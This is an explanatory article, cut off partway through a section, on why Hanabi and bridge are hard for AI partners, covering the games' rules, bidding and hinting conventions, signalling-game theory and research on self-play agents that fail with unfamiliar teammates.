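# Why partnership card games are hard for AI, and what they teach about cooperation with people

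## How do bridge and Hanabi work, and what makes them partnership games?

Contract bridge and Hanabi are card games in which partners share a result but have different information. Bridge is a contest between two pairs, while in Hanabi, which the French designer Antoine Bauza published in 2010, all the players form one team against the deck. Both games forbid partners to talk freely about their cards, so a player can inform a partner only by making a legal move, and every move has consequences beyond what it communicates. AI researchers use both games as test cases because a program cannot play either well unless it and its partner agree on what their moves mean.

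### The rules of Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold five cards each, or four if there are four or five players. They hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone sees every hand except their own.

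On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card, or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that colour or rank in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card wins back a token if any are missing. A player can play a card even without knowing what it is. If the card is the next one in its stack, it joins the stack. Otherwise, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement.

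The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25, but scores zero if it loses all its lives. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, uses this zero-score rule, whereas much of the earlier research credited a failed team with the cards it had already played. The choice of rule matters a good deal when partners do not understand each other, though it may matter little when they do.

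A Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, by Bard and colleagues' count: the eight it starts with, up to 17 regained through discards, and four earned by completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). The limit is lower with more than two players. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs to know both the colour and the rank of a card to identify it fully. One hint can cover several cards, but there still aren't enough hints to identify every card fully, so good players must get more out of a hint than its literal content.

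One turn from a four-player position in the same paper shows how they do it. The players, here called Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, take turns in that order. The yellow stack has reached 2 and the white stack 1, while red and blue are still empty. It is Ann's turn, and she knows nothing about her own cards. She can see that Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which has already been played and is no longer useful. She also sees a blue 1 that Carla could play now.

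Ann could point out Ben's 1s, but then he would not know which to play, so she uses a token to point out his only red card instead. From the hint alone, Ben learns that this card is red and his others are not. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so before he allows for the cards he can see, there is a three in ten chance that this one is playable, and playing it would be reckless. But Ben can also ask why Ann chose this hint when Carla had a blue 1 ready to play. The most likely reason is that his red card is playable now, so on his turn he plays it and starts the red stack. He may also suspect that he holds another 1 that is useless, since Ann named the colour and not the rank.

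A player's *belief* is the set of probabilities they assign to the cards they cannot see. Ben's belief about his red card rose from three in ten to near certainty because of what he assumed about Ann. If she had been hinting at random, the same move would have lost the team a life more than half the time.

### The rules of bridge

In bridge, four players form two partnerships, North and South against East and West. Each player gets 13 cards and at first sees only those. The auction comes before the card play, but the play is easier to explain.

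The players play 13 tricks. Each player plays one card per trick, and must follow the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins, unless a player with none left plays a trump, a card of the suit that outranks the others for that deal. The auction determines which suit is trumps, if any, and how many tricks one side must take.

A bid names a number from one to seven and either a trump suit or "no trumps". The number counts tricks above six, so 2♣ is an offer to take eight tricks with clubs as trumps. Seven numbers and five denominations (the four suits and no trumps) make 35 possible bids, and each new bid must rank above the last. A bid with a higher number always ranks higher, and bids with the same number rank, from lowest to highest, clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, no trumps. Instead of bidding, a player can Pass, Double an opponent's bid to raise the stakes,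 or Redouble to raise them again. That gives 38 calls in all, though they are never all available at once. When three players in a row pass, the last bid becomes the contract.

The scoring gives partners a reason to communicate. A side that bids and makes "game" (nine tricks in no trumps, ten with hearts or spades, eleven with clubs or diamonds) collects a large bonus, and a contract for twelve or thirteen tricks earns a larger one. A side that takes the tricks without having bid for them gets no such bonus, and a side that bids too high loses points. So partners want to find out, while the bidding is still low, whether their combined hands are worth a high contract. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) say these bonuses are why players use low bids as messages. They note that a player with a weak hand may instead bid high at once, to leave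 the opponents less room to exchange messages.

### A bid that does not mean what it says

Players estimate a hand's strength by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. Suppose North holds ♠KJ74 ♥A6 ♦KQ83 ♣K95, which is 16 points, and South holds ♠AQ83 ♥K952 ♦74 ♣J62, which is 10. East and West pass throughout.

| Call | Literal offer | Meaning by agreement |
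|---|---|---|
| North: 1NT | Seven tricks without trumps | A balanced hand with 15 to 17 points |
| South: 2♣ | Eight tricks with clubs as trumps | A question: do you have four hearts or four spades? |
| North: 2♠ | Eight tricks with spades as trumps | Four spades, but not four hearts |
| South: 4♠ | Ten tricks with spades as trumps | The literal offer |

South bids 2♣ to ask whether North has four hearts or four spades, not to show interest in clubs. This is the Stayman convention, named after the American player who first described it in print, in 1945. It helps because a pair with 26 points and eight hearts or eight spades between them makes game in that suit about 80% of the time, against about 60% for game in no trumps. ACBL's *SAYC System Notes* (2003) include Stayman in Standard American Yellow Card, a simple set of agreements from the American Contract Bridge League that casual partners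 often use online. Georgia Tech Bridge Club's *Standard American Yellow Card* lists the replies: 2♦ with neither four-card suit, 2♥ with four hearts or with both, and 2♠ with four spades. North's 2♠ therefore also rules out four hearts.

Suppose North has never heard of Stayman and passes 2♣. South then needs eight tricks with clubs as trumps, although the opponents hold seven of the thirteen clubs. If South takes only seven, the pair loses 50 points. In a team match, two other players hold the same North and South cards at a second table, and if they bid and make 4♠ they score 420. (Both scores assume the lower of bridge's two bonus levels.) Teams convert the 470-point gap into *International Match Points*, or IMPs, on a compressed scale that keeps a few wild deals from deciding a match. A gap of 470 is worth 10 IMPs and a gap of 1,000 only 14. One misunderstood call can therefore outweigh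 many deals of slightly better judgement. The programs that Lockhart and colleagues compared all finished within one IMP per deal, on average, of the standard computer opponent.

Most research on bridge programs of this kind covers only the auction. Lockhart and colleagues stop each deal when the bidding ends and score the contract by its *double-dummy result*, the outcome if all four players saw every card and played perfectly. This keeps mistakes in the card play from affecting the comparison of bidding. It also leaves out a disadvantage of communication, since in a full game the defenders can use whatever the auction revealed. They accept this simplification and cite a statistical study by a world-class player who found that expert results were close to double-dummy results on average.

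### What partners have to share

A *convention* is a shared rule about what a move means, and it works because both partners follow it. Ben follows the convention "if you point out a single card, I should play it" when he interprets the red hint, even if he and Ann never discussed it. Stayman is also a convention, but while a thoughtful beginner could work out Ann's meaning from her situation, nobody could work out from the rules of bridge that 2♣ is a question about hearts and spades.

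Stayman's 2♣ is an *arbitrary convention*, meaning that partners could replace it with an equally good one, so a newcomer cannot work out by reasoning alone which one they use. The next bid up, 2♦, also varies. After 1NT, it shows five hearts in Standard American Yellow Card. In the original version of Precision, another set of agreements, a player bids 2♦ to ask whether partner has a four-card heart or spade suit, and the bid commits the pair to game. Either meaning works if both partners use it, but if each uses a different one, they will misunderstand each other. Bridge players call a partnership's full set of agreements its *bidding system*, and some expert pairs keep hundreds of pages of notes on theirs.

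Conventions also constrain one another. A pair that uses 2♣ as a question can no longer use it to say "I have long clubs, let us stop here", because North could not tell the two messages apart. For this reason, Bard and colleagues treat communication as a property of a player's *policy*, the complete rule for choosing a move from what the player has seen so far. How a partner should read a signal depends on every other situation in which the player would have sent it, and on when the player would have kept quiet. Learning programs do not store a list of conventions, so researchers infer them from how the programs play.

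Hanabi isolates this problem better than bridge does, because its players share a single score and have no reason to hide anything from each other. In bridge, partners share a score, but their opponents hear every call and are entitled to know what the partners have agreed it means. Opponents can also block a call. If East had bid 3♦ over North's 1NT, South could not legally have bid 2♣. Bridge players also mostly describe hands that only they can see, whereas Ann was telling Ben about cards that everyone except him could see.

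### Why researchers proposed Hanabi as a test

By 2019 programs had beaten the best humans at chess, Go and two-player poker, all games of pure opposition. Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, argued that Hanabi, unlike those games, requires reasoning about what a teammate believes and intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They pointed out that human beginners show this ability in their first game, when they hint at playable cards and trust a partial hint enough to act on it. This evidence is informal. The team did not measure human play, partly because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which would distort the data.

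"The Hanabi Challenge" sets two tasks for AI agents. The first is *self-play*, in which an agent trains or plays with copies of itself. The second is playing with unfamiliar teammates after seeing ten of those teammates' own games. To show how different the two tasks are, the researchers took the ten best agents from separate training runs of one learning method, added the best agent from a second method, and had every pair play 1,000 two-player games. Testing agents with partners they were not trained with is called *cross-play*. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored close to zero with every partner except their own copy.

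The agents' habits help explain the collapse. One used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard its fourth card. Another used different colours to show which card its partner should play. Attempts to pair some of the learners with SmartBot, a program with hand-written conventions, always ended in a crash because the learners made moves that SmartBot assumed no one would make.

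Those agents were weak by later standards, but making agents stronger did not by itself close the gap between partners. Programs that trained with copies of themselves became very strong at Hanabi, and similar practice improved programs at bridge bidding, but many of them relied on *private conventions*, which are known to one set of partners and neither disclosed to others nor easily inferred by them. This is puzzling because the object of Hanabi is to cooperate, and all of these agents had learned to do so nearly without fault. People who learn the game from the same rulebook can play reasonably well with a stranger, while a program can practise for millions of games and still play well only with copies of itself.

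## Why is practice against oneself enough for chess but not for a partnership?

Unlike the Hanabi agents, programs that learned chess or Go through self-play also play well with players they have never met. Much of the difference comes from the games themselves, because learning separately doesn't put either opponent at a disadvantage but can leave partners with incompatible strategies.

### Why a chess strategy works against strangers

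In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A game can have many equilibria, so players who trained separately may have learned different ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, this doesn't hurt either player.

Suppose one pair of players has reached an equilibrium in which White follows strategy W1 and Black follows B1, while another pair has reached W2 and B2. Now the second White player meets the first Black player. Write u(W2, B1) for White's average score in the new match. W1 is White's best reply to B1, so W2 cannot score more against B1 than W1 does. B2 is Black's best reply to W2, so B1 cannot hold White to less than B2 does. Hence:

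u(W1, B1) ≥ u(W2, B1) ≥ u(W2, B2)

The same reasoning for W1 against B2 gives u(W2, B2) ≥ u(W1, B2) ≥ u(W1, B1), so all four scores are equal. W2 therefore scores the same against the stranger, B1, as it did against B2 in training. It also scores at least that much against every other opponent, because B2 was the strongest reply to it.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property interchangeability and noted that every two-player zero-sum game has it. It rests on John von Neumann's 1928 theorem that each side has a strategy that guarantees it a fixed value whatever the other side does. The theorem also helps explain why practice works. Lockhart and colleagues point out that once neither player in such a game can improve alone, both are playing optimally, so a program can reach optimal play by improving one side at a time. In an early procedure called fictitious play, each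 player keeps choosing the best reply to the opponent's past moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), this leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but not in every game.

Chess programs only approximate an equilibrium, so a stranger may still find a weakness that practice missed. An equilibrium strategy may beat a weak opponent by less than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent's mistakes would. But chess opponents do not need to agree on anything beforehand.

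Nash's paper also contains a small game that lacks this property and that Nash classed as "unsolvable". Two players each choose one of two options. Both gain 1 if their choices match, and both lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. But if a player who learned to choose the first option meets one who learned to choose the second, both lose 10, although each is playing perfectly by the standard of their own training.

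### Why a bridge pair is not a single player

Bridge has this difficulty too, even though the two pairs are opponents and one pair's gain is the other's loss. The chess argument applies to bridge if each pair counts as one player whose strategy is a complete plan for both partners. A pair with an equilibrium plan will then not lose on average, whoever its opponents are. But this guarantee depends on both partners following the plan, so it may not hold if North keeps the plan and gets a new South.

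*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies teams whose members share a payoff but must choose independently. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) uses a game with three pennies to show how much a team can lose by choosing independently. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team scores 1 if all three match. The teammates need to be unpredictable, because if they always chose heads, the opponent could always choose tails. If each teammate tosses a separate coin, both match the opponent a quarter of the time, and Farina proves that no pair of independent strategies guarantees more. If they instead agree beforehand to follow the same secret coin toss, they always match each other and score half the time.

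Von Neumann's theorem fails for the independent teammates because they can guarantee only 1/4 if they must commit first, but can get 1/2 if the opponent commits first. The theorem holds again once the teammates can share a coin flip. Farina's example of this arrangement is bridge, where partners can agree on tactics before the game but can then communicate only through actions that everyone sees.

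If a player from one such team partners with a player from another, each still follows the plan that worked in their old team. But they follow different coins, so the new team is back to scoring a quarter of the time.

### A game with many perfect conventions

The penny players need to share only a coin toss, but bridge and Hanabi partners have to understand their signals the same way. The philosopher David Lewis analysed this problem in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, a sexton can see what the British soldiers are doing and signals to Paul Revere, so that he knows what warning to give. The sexton hangs no lanterns in a belfry if the soldiers are staying at home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. Any other way of matching the three numbers to the three messages would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it.

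A card version of Lewis's game makes it easy to calculate how many points partners lose when their conventions don't match. A sender sees one of *n* equally likely hands and sends one of *n* signals. The receiver sees only the signal and names a hand. The pair scores 1 if the receiver is right and 0 otherwise. In a perfect convention, every hand has its own signal and the receiver reads each signal correctly. The sender can choose any of *n* signals for the first hand, any of the remaining *n* − 1 for the next, and so on, so there are *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, or *n*!, perfect conventions. That is 120 for five hands and about 10⁴⁰ for 35, the number of bids in bridge.

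Suppose two agents each learn a perfect convention by playing with a copy of themselves, and then the first signals its hand to the second. If the second agent is equally likely to have learned any such convention, it is equally likely to interpret the signal as any of the *n* hands. Its chance of identifying the right hand is therefore 1/*n*, the same as if it ignored the signal and guessed. For five hands, that is 0.2.

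The average hides a wide spread. If the sender's convention is fixed and the receiver's can be any of the 120, the results are as follows:

| Hands named correctly, out of five | Number of receiver conventions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |

More than a third of the pairings never succeed, so they do worse than guessing. Self-play doesn't reveal this because it always pairs a policy with a copy of itself. The sender's and receiver's meanings match automatically, so all 120 conventions earn the same perfect score. *Convention for One* (2026) describes a human parallel, arguing that one person can develop arbitrary conventions to coordinate their past and future selves. Such a convention can work perfectly even if nobody else knows it.

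The assumption that every convention is equally likely is reasonable for simple learners. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) gave the sender an urn of signals for each hand and the receiver an urn of answers for each signal. Both drew balls at random, and after a success each returned the ball with a duplicate. Nothing in the game favours one signal over another, and Barrett reports that every assignment of meanings occurs. Bridge bids and Hanabi hints are less interchangeable, because each has its own effects on the game. 1/*n* therefore describes the extreme case, in which a newcomer has no clue to what a signal means.

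### How learners get stuck

Conventions are also hard to change. Suppose two partners have a perfect convention and the sender alone swaps the signals for two hands. The receiver gets both hands wrong, and the score drops from 1 to (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 0.6 with five hands. If the receiver made the same swap too, the score would stay at 1. A learning method that tests one player's changes at a time finds only that the swap lowers the score, so it keeps the old convention.

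It doesn't matter which convention a pair settles on if all are equally good, but in bridge some bidding systems are better than others, and a pair can settle on a poor one that neither partner has any reason to abandon alone. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, compare this to two people who are used to speaking one language. Neither gains by switching alone, even if the other knows the second language better. Their method, joint policy search, therefore tries changes at several decision points together, including changes by both partners.

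A pair can also get stuck before it has any convention. If the sender picks signals at random and the receiver ignores them, they score 1/*n*. The sender cannot improve the score alone because the receiver ignores the signals, and the receiver cannot improve it alone because the signals carry no information. This too is an equilibrium, although a fragile one. In the simplest case, with equally likely hands, Skyrms reports in *Signals* that evolutionary processes move away from it, since any slight accidental link between hands and signals gives the receiver something to exploit.

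A pair can also settle on a convention that works only partly. In some of Barrett's runs with three hands, two signals came to mean hand A, while the third stood for both B and C. The pair then scored about 2/3. To fix this, the sender would have to reserve one of A's two signals for C, and the receiver would have to start reading it that way. Neither gains by changing alone, because the receiver would still answer A if only the sender changed, and the pair would get some of the As wrong if only the receiver did. After a million plays, about 10% of runs with three hands had failed to reach 80% success, as had 22% with four hands and 59% with eight.

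When the three hands were equally likely, 92 of Barrett's 100 runs produced a perfect convention, but none of 100 did when one hand came up 80% of the time. A receiver who always names the common hand is already right 80% of the time, and so has less to gain from learning to tell the other two apart.

Better learning rules can avoid these traps. Barrett found that removing balls after failures, as well as adding them after successes, raised the share of successful four-hand runs from 78% to 99%. People seem to use a different rule. In an experiment by Calvin Cochran and Jeffrey Barrett, they kept a meaning while it worked and dropped it only after several failures in a row. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) draws on this experiment and proves that two players who follow this rule will eventually reach a perfect convention. These rules don't help players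 with a stranger, though, because two pairs that both learn perfectly may settle on different conventions from the same set of *n*!. Swapping partners then brings the expected score back to 1/*n*.

### The formal model and its worst case

Researchers model this kind of cooperation as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state, which in Hanabi includes the order of the deck, the cards in each hand and the tokens left. Each agent receives its own partial observation of the state and bases its actions only on what it has observed so far. The agents' combined actions determine a shared reward and the probability of each possible next state. The aim is to find a joint policy, made up of one policy for each agent, with the highest expected total reward. Hanabi fits this model directly, and a bridge pair fits it if the opponents' policies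 are fixed, because the opponents can then be treated as part of the world.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method can solve every problem of finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a limited number of steps in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time needed is probably doubly exponential. For a size of 10, an exponential such as 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has more than 300 digits. Known exact methods for a single agent with partial information need only exponential time.

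Their proof relies on the need for separate answers to fit together. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square of a huge grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. The agents are penalised if they name different tiles for the same square or, for neighbouring squares, tiles that may not lie side by side. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether a valid tiling exists is already a very hard problem.

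The theorem is about the hardest problems in a very broad class, so it does not show that Hanabi or bridge is among them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies much easier problems in the class, such as those in which each agent affects only its own part of the world and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. Hanabi is not one of these, because one player's hint changes what another player knows. But the theorem is about finding the best joint policy, and programs can play extremely well without finding it.

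More importantly for partnerships, Bernstein and colleagues assume that one planner writes the policies for all the agents. The signalling game is trivial for such a planner, who can pick any of the *n*! conventions and give it to every player. Strangers score 1/*n* in the same game because they have no shared convention. Faster computers would help with the planner's problem, but a newcomer still wouldn't know which convention the others are using.

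### How people choose among equal conventions

Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though they would have followed an alternative if the others had. This explains why conventions last, but not how people first settle on one. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each should go wherever the other goes, but they can't work out where that is from the payoffs alone. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory of how rational players should choose among equilibria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theory has each friend pick at random in this case, so they would miss each other half the time.

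People often do better. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not discuss it first, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. He called such a choice a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. Lewis used the idea to explain how conventions begin. People may first coordinate by chance, by agreement or by choosing whatever stands out, and each success makes the same choice more prominent the next time.

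Philosophers have objected that this explains too little. Margaret Gilbert argued that an option's prominence gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they can also expect the others to choose it. Sometimes no option stands out, as with five unlabelled signals. Shared experience does not remove the difficulty either. Robert Sugden pointed out that people can form different expectations from the same past, so partners who learn from each other's behaviour must already agree on which patterns are likely to continue.

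Focal points therefore depend on what people have in common. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, which compared people with more than 20 language models. They used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where participants tried to give the same answer as someone they could not talk to. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help. One model often argued at length, then fell back on rules such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models did as well as humans or better, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

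Many conventions are less arbitrary than a choice between identical restaurants. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science, argues that arbitrariness is a matter of degree and depends on how likely each possible convention was to emerge. In Hanabi, Ann's red hint to Ben is only slightly arbitrary, while a colour hint that means "discard your fourth card" is much more so.

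## How can a legal move carry a message in Hanabi?

Ben learned more from Ann's red hint than its literal content because he could ask why she had chosen it. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the literal content of a hint *grounded* information, since it depends only on the cards. Ben's inference from Ann's choice depends on how she chooses her moves. He can also make such inferences from a play, a discard, or the absence of a hint he expected.

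### How much should Ben infer?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if Ben knows how often Ann would give this hint in each situation. Before he thinks about her reasons, the probability that his red card is a playable 1 is 0.3. Suppose Ann gives the hint with probability 0.8 when the card is a playable 1, and with probability 0.1 when it is anything else. Then:

P(playable | hint) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

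In about 30 of every 100 positions where Ben's card is red, the card will be a 1. Ann will give the hint in 24 of those 30 positions and in 7 of the other 70, so 24 of her 31 hints will point to a playable card.

Carla's blue 1 strengthens the inference because it makes Ann less likely to use a token to hint at a useless red card. If the chance of that falls from 0.1 to 0.02, Ben's probability rises to about 0.94.

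Suppose Ben has a new partner who uses colour hints to mean "keep this card for later". This partner gives the red hint with probability 0.1 when the card is a playable 1 and 0.8 otherwise. After a red hint, the correct probability that the card is a playable 1 is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. If Ben still uses Ann's numbers, he gets 0.77, plays the card, and loses a life about 19 times in 20. His arithmetic is correct, but he has used the wrong model of his partner. He would have done better to ignore the choice of hint and stay at 0.3.

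The damage can be worse when a player treats some moves as impossible. SmartBot, the program with hand-written conventions, interprets every move as if another SmartBot had made it. With an unfamiliar partner, SmartBot can therefore rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards, as Bard and colleagues explain. This corresponds to dividing by zero in Bayes' rule.

### The finesse

People can avoid some of these errors by agreeing on conventions beforehand. The H-Group, a community of online players, does this at the start of each game and publishes its conventions, according to its *About* page. A player who gives a hint asking a teammate to play a card promises that either the card is playable now or the team holds the missing cards that lead up to it, according to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*.

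The *finesse* uses this promise to get a player to play a card that nobody has given a hint about. In the example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, the next red card the team needs is the 3. Ben holds it without knowing, and Carla holds the red 4.

1. Ann points out Carla's red card.
2. Ben sees that it is a 4, which the team cannot play yet. If Ann has not made a mistake, somebody must hold the red 3.
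3. Ben looks for it first among the cards that have already received hints, because the convention gives those priority. None of them fits, so the red 3 must be among his own unhinted cards.
4. By convention, it is the leftmost of these, which is also the newest. Ben plays it blind, and it is the red 3.
5. Carla knew only that her card was red. She sees Ben's blind play straight after the hint, concludes that she has the next red card, and plays the 4.

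One hint token has led to two plays, which matters because a game allows at most 29 hints. H-Group's *The Finesse (Question 1)* lists five legal hints in another position and recommends the finesse for the same reason.

Much of the finesse follows from common sense. Bard and colleagues find one in the position where Ann gave her red hint. She could instead have pointed out a 2 in Carla's hand. Carla would probably take it for the white 2, which is playable, but it is the red 2. Ben can see that Carla is about to make a mistake and ask why Ann would cause it. The sensible explanation is that he holds the red 1 and can play it first. Players might work that out without any agreement, but Ben still wouldn't know which of his cards is the red 1. For that he needs the rule that it is his leftmost unhinted card, and a group could have chosen a different position.

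If Ben misses the message and discards, Carla keeps thinking that her red 4 is the red 3. H-Group players therefore usually respond to a finesse at once, even if they have another good move. In a *bluff*, a hint looks like a finesse, but the blind card turns out to be some other playable card. H-Group players allow a bluff only if the next player would make the blind play even if they didn't know that bluffs exist.

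Some H-Group messages use no token. When an opening hint identifies several 1s in a player's hand, the player normally plays them in a fixed order. By skipping one, the player tells the next player to keep the card that they would otherwise discard first.

In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the system, which has 25 levels. Chen's friends rarely got a perfect score in casual games. Chen found that a team using only the basic conventions could get one more often than not if it made few mistakes. This is one player's recollection, and the players were also gaining experience, but it suggests how much a team can gain from shared meanings. The group requires its conventions to be "intuitive and easy to remember", and its stronger players sometimes reject an efficient hint because a teammate might misread it. Other groups use other conventions. Board Game Arena, an online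 game site, lets the person who opens a table display the convention in use, and warns that games go badly when teammates interpret hints very differently.

### Hints as a code

A hint can carry much more information if nobody needs to find it intuitive. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) borrows a method from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or blue hat and can see every hat except their own. They guess their own colours aloud, in turn. The first says "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. That guess is right only half the time, but it lets the other four work out their own colours with certainty.

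A Hanabi hand is like a hat, since everyone can see it except its owner. Arthur O'Dwyer, who wrote SmartBot, gives a small example in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (quuxplusone, 2018). Four players want to know whether their leftmost cards are playable. They agree that the player giving a hint will count the playable leftmost cards in the other three hands. A colour hint means the count is even, and a rank hint means it is odd. It doesn't matter who receives the hint or which cards it points out.

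In O'Dwyer's position, Ann sees that Carla's and Dev's leftmost cards are playable and Ben's is not. The count is two, so she gives a colour hint and points out Dev's two red cards. Each partner now counts the playable leftmost cards in the other two partners' hands:

| Player | Leftmost card | Playable cards seen in the other two partners' hands | Conclusion from "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Red 4 | 2 | Mine is not playable |
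| Carla | Yellow 3 | 1 | Mine is playable |
| Dev | Green 2 | 1 | Mine is playable |

All three draw the right conclusion from one hint. But if Dev were a newcomer who assumed, as Ben did earlier, that a hint points to a card worth playing, Dev would play one of the two red 3s and lose a life, because the red stack has only reached 1. A newcomer who knew about the code but thought that colour meant "odd" would get the wrong answer every time. A newcomer could not safely give hints in Ann's place either, because three people would take every ordinary colour hint to mean that the count was even. The code is an arbitrary convention, since the reversed version works just as well for a team that shares it.

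Cox and colleagues' version for five players uses eight numbers instead of two. Each hand gets a number from 0 to 7 according to fixed priorities. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. The player giving the hint adds up the four partners' numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8 (the sum *modulo* 8). The player signals a remainder of 0 to 3 with a rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth partner along, and 4 to 7 with a colour hint to the same partners.

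In their example the numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6, so the player gives the third partner a colour hint. The second partner sees the hands worth 0, 0 and 2, subtracts their total from 6, and gets 4, which means "discard the first card". The fourth partner subtracts 0 + 4 + 0 from 6 and gets 2, which means "play the third card".

The hint selects one of eight messages, or three bits of information. It gives each of four partners a separate three-bit instruction because each subtracts a different total, while the finesse instructs two players.

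Over a million simulated games with five players, this strategy averaged 23.00 points. A more complex version, in which the numbers narrow down what a card is, averaged 24.68. In Cox and colleagues' simulations, players who cheated by looking at their own cards and then followed simple rules averaged 24.87. The researchers ask whether any legal strategy could do better. WTFWThat, Jeff Wu's program based on the same idea, later averaged 24.89 with five players in Bard and colleagues' tests. With two players it averaged only 19.45, because there is just one partner to inform and there are fewer hints to choose from.

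Cox and colleagues believe people could use the simpler strategy after a little practice. O'Dwyer doubts that such codes are practical for people, who are not good at this kind of mental arithmetic. Either way, somebody would have to teach the code first, because a newcomer who watched Ann point out two red 3s could not guess that she was counting leftmost cards.

### Learning to signal with a public belief

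Wu wrote WTFWThat's code by hand. A program that learns its own conventions has to solve a circular problem, because the meaning of Ann's hint depends on her policy, and her best policy depends on how Ben will interpret her hints. If each player models what the other believes about their own beliefs, and so on, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) avoids this with a *public belief*, the set of probabilities that an onlooker would assign to the hidden cards after seeing every move but nobody's hand. It uses only public information, so all players can calculate it and get the same result.

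On each turn, BAD uses the public belief to choose a rule for the player about to move. The rule gives a move for every set of cards the player might see. A simple rule might be "if your partner's newest card is playable, hint red; otherwise discard". The player applies the rule to the cards they actually see. Everyone knows the rule, so if the player hints red, everyone can eliminate the hands that would have led to a discard. This is Ben's calculation with likelihoods of 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.1.

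A learning program also has to experiment. BAD does this by trying out whole rules for choosing moves. The players share a random seed, so they all draw the same rule, and a partner can still interpret an unusual move. Two Hanabi players can start with about 6 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, too many for BAD to calculate the exact probability of each. It instead keeps approximate probabilities for each card and updates them by testing the rule on thousands of sampled hands.

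Foerster and colleagues tried BAD only with two players. It averaged 23.92 points and played a perfect game 58.6% of the time. It averaged 24.17 under the rule used in training, which let a team keep its points after losing all its lives. They estimated that about 40% of the players' information about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

In one of those conventions, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next more than 80% of the time. If Ben had been BAD's partner and had interpreted a red hint the way he interpreted Ann's, he would often have played the wrong card.

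David Wu, who wrote a rule-based Hanabi program called FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games and found most of the hints understandable. He saw no sign of, for instance, a code that changed with the turn number, though nothing in the training ruled one out. He also found that BAD so reliably protected a partner's newest card when it was a 5, or the last remaining copy of a card, that the partner could infer from almost any other move that the card was neither. Wu's comments are anecdotal, but they show that a learned convention can be consistent and sensible and still differ from what a person would expect.

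### When practice blurs the message

Most learning programs experiment more simply than BAD does. They usually make the move that currently seems best, called the *greedy* move, but occasionally make a random one to see what happens. This is a problem in Hanabi because the partner cannot tell a deliberate hint from a random one.

Random moves weaken hints about rare hands the most. Suppose Ann's greedy policy is to give a certain hint only when Ben has a hand that comes up once in 100 deals. If she always followed the policy, Ben could be certain he had that hand whenever he saw the hint. Now suppose that one time in ten she instead picks at random among 20 moves. She gives the hint with probability 0.905 when Ben has that hand and 0.005 when he does not, so the probability that he has it when he sees the hint is 0.00905 / (0.00905 + 0.00495), or about 65%. Ben then has less reason to learn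 to respond to the hint, so Ann gains less by giving it.

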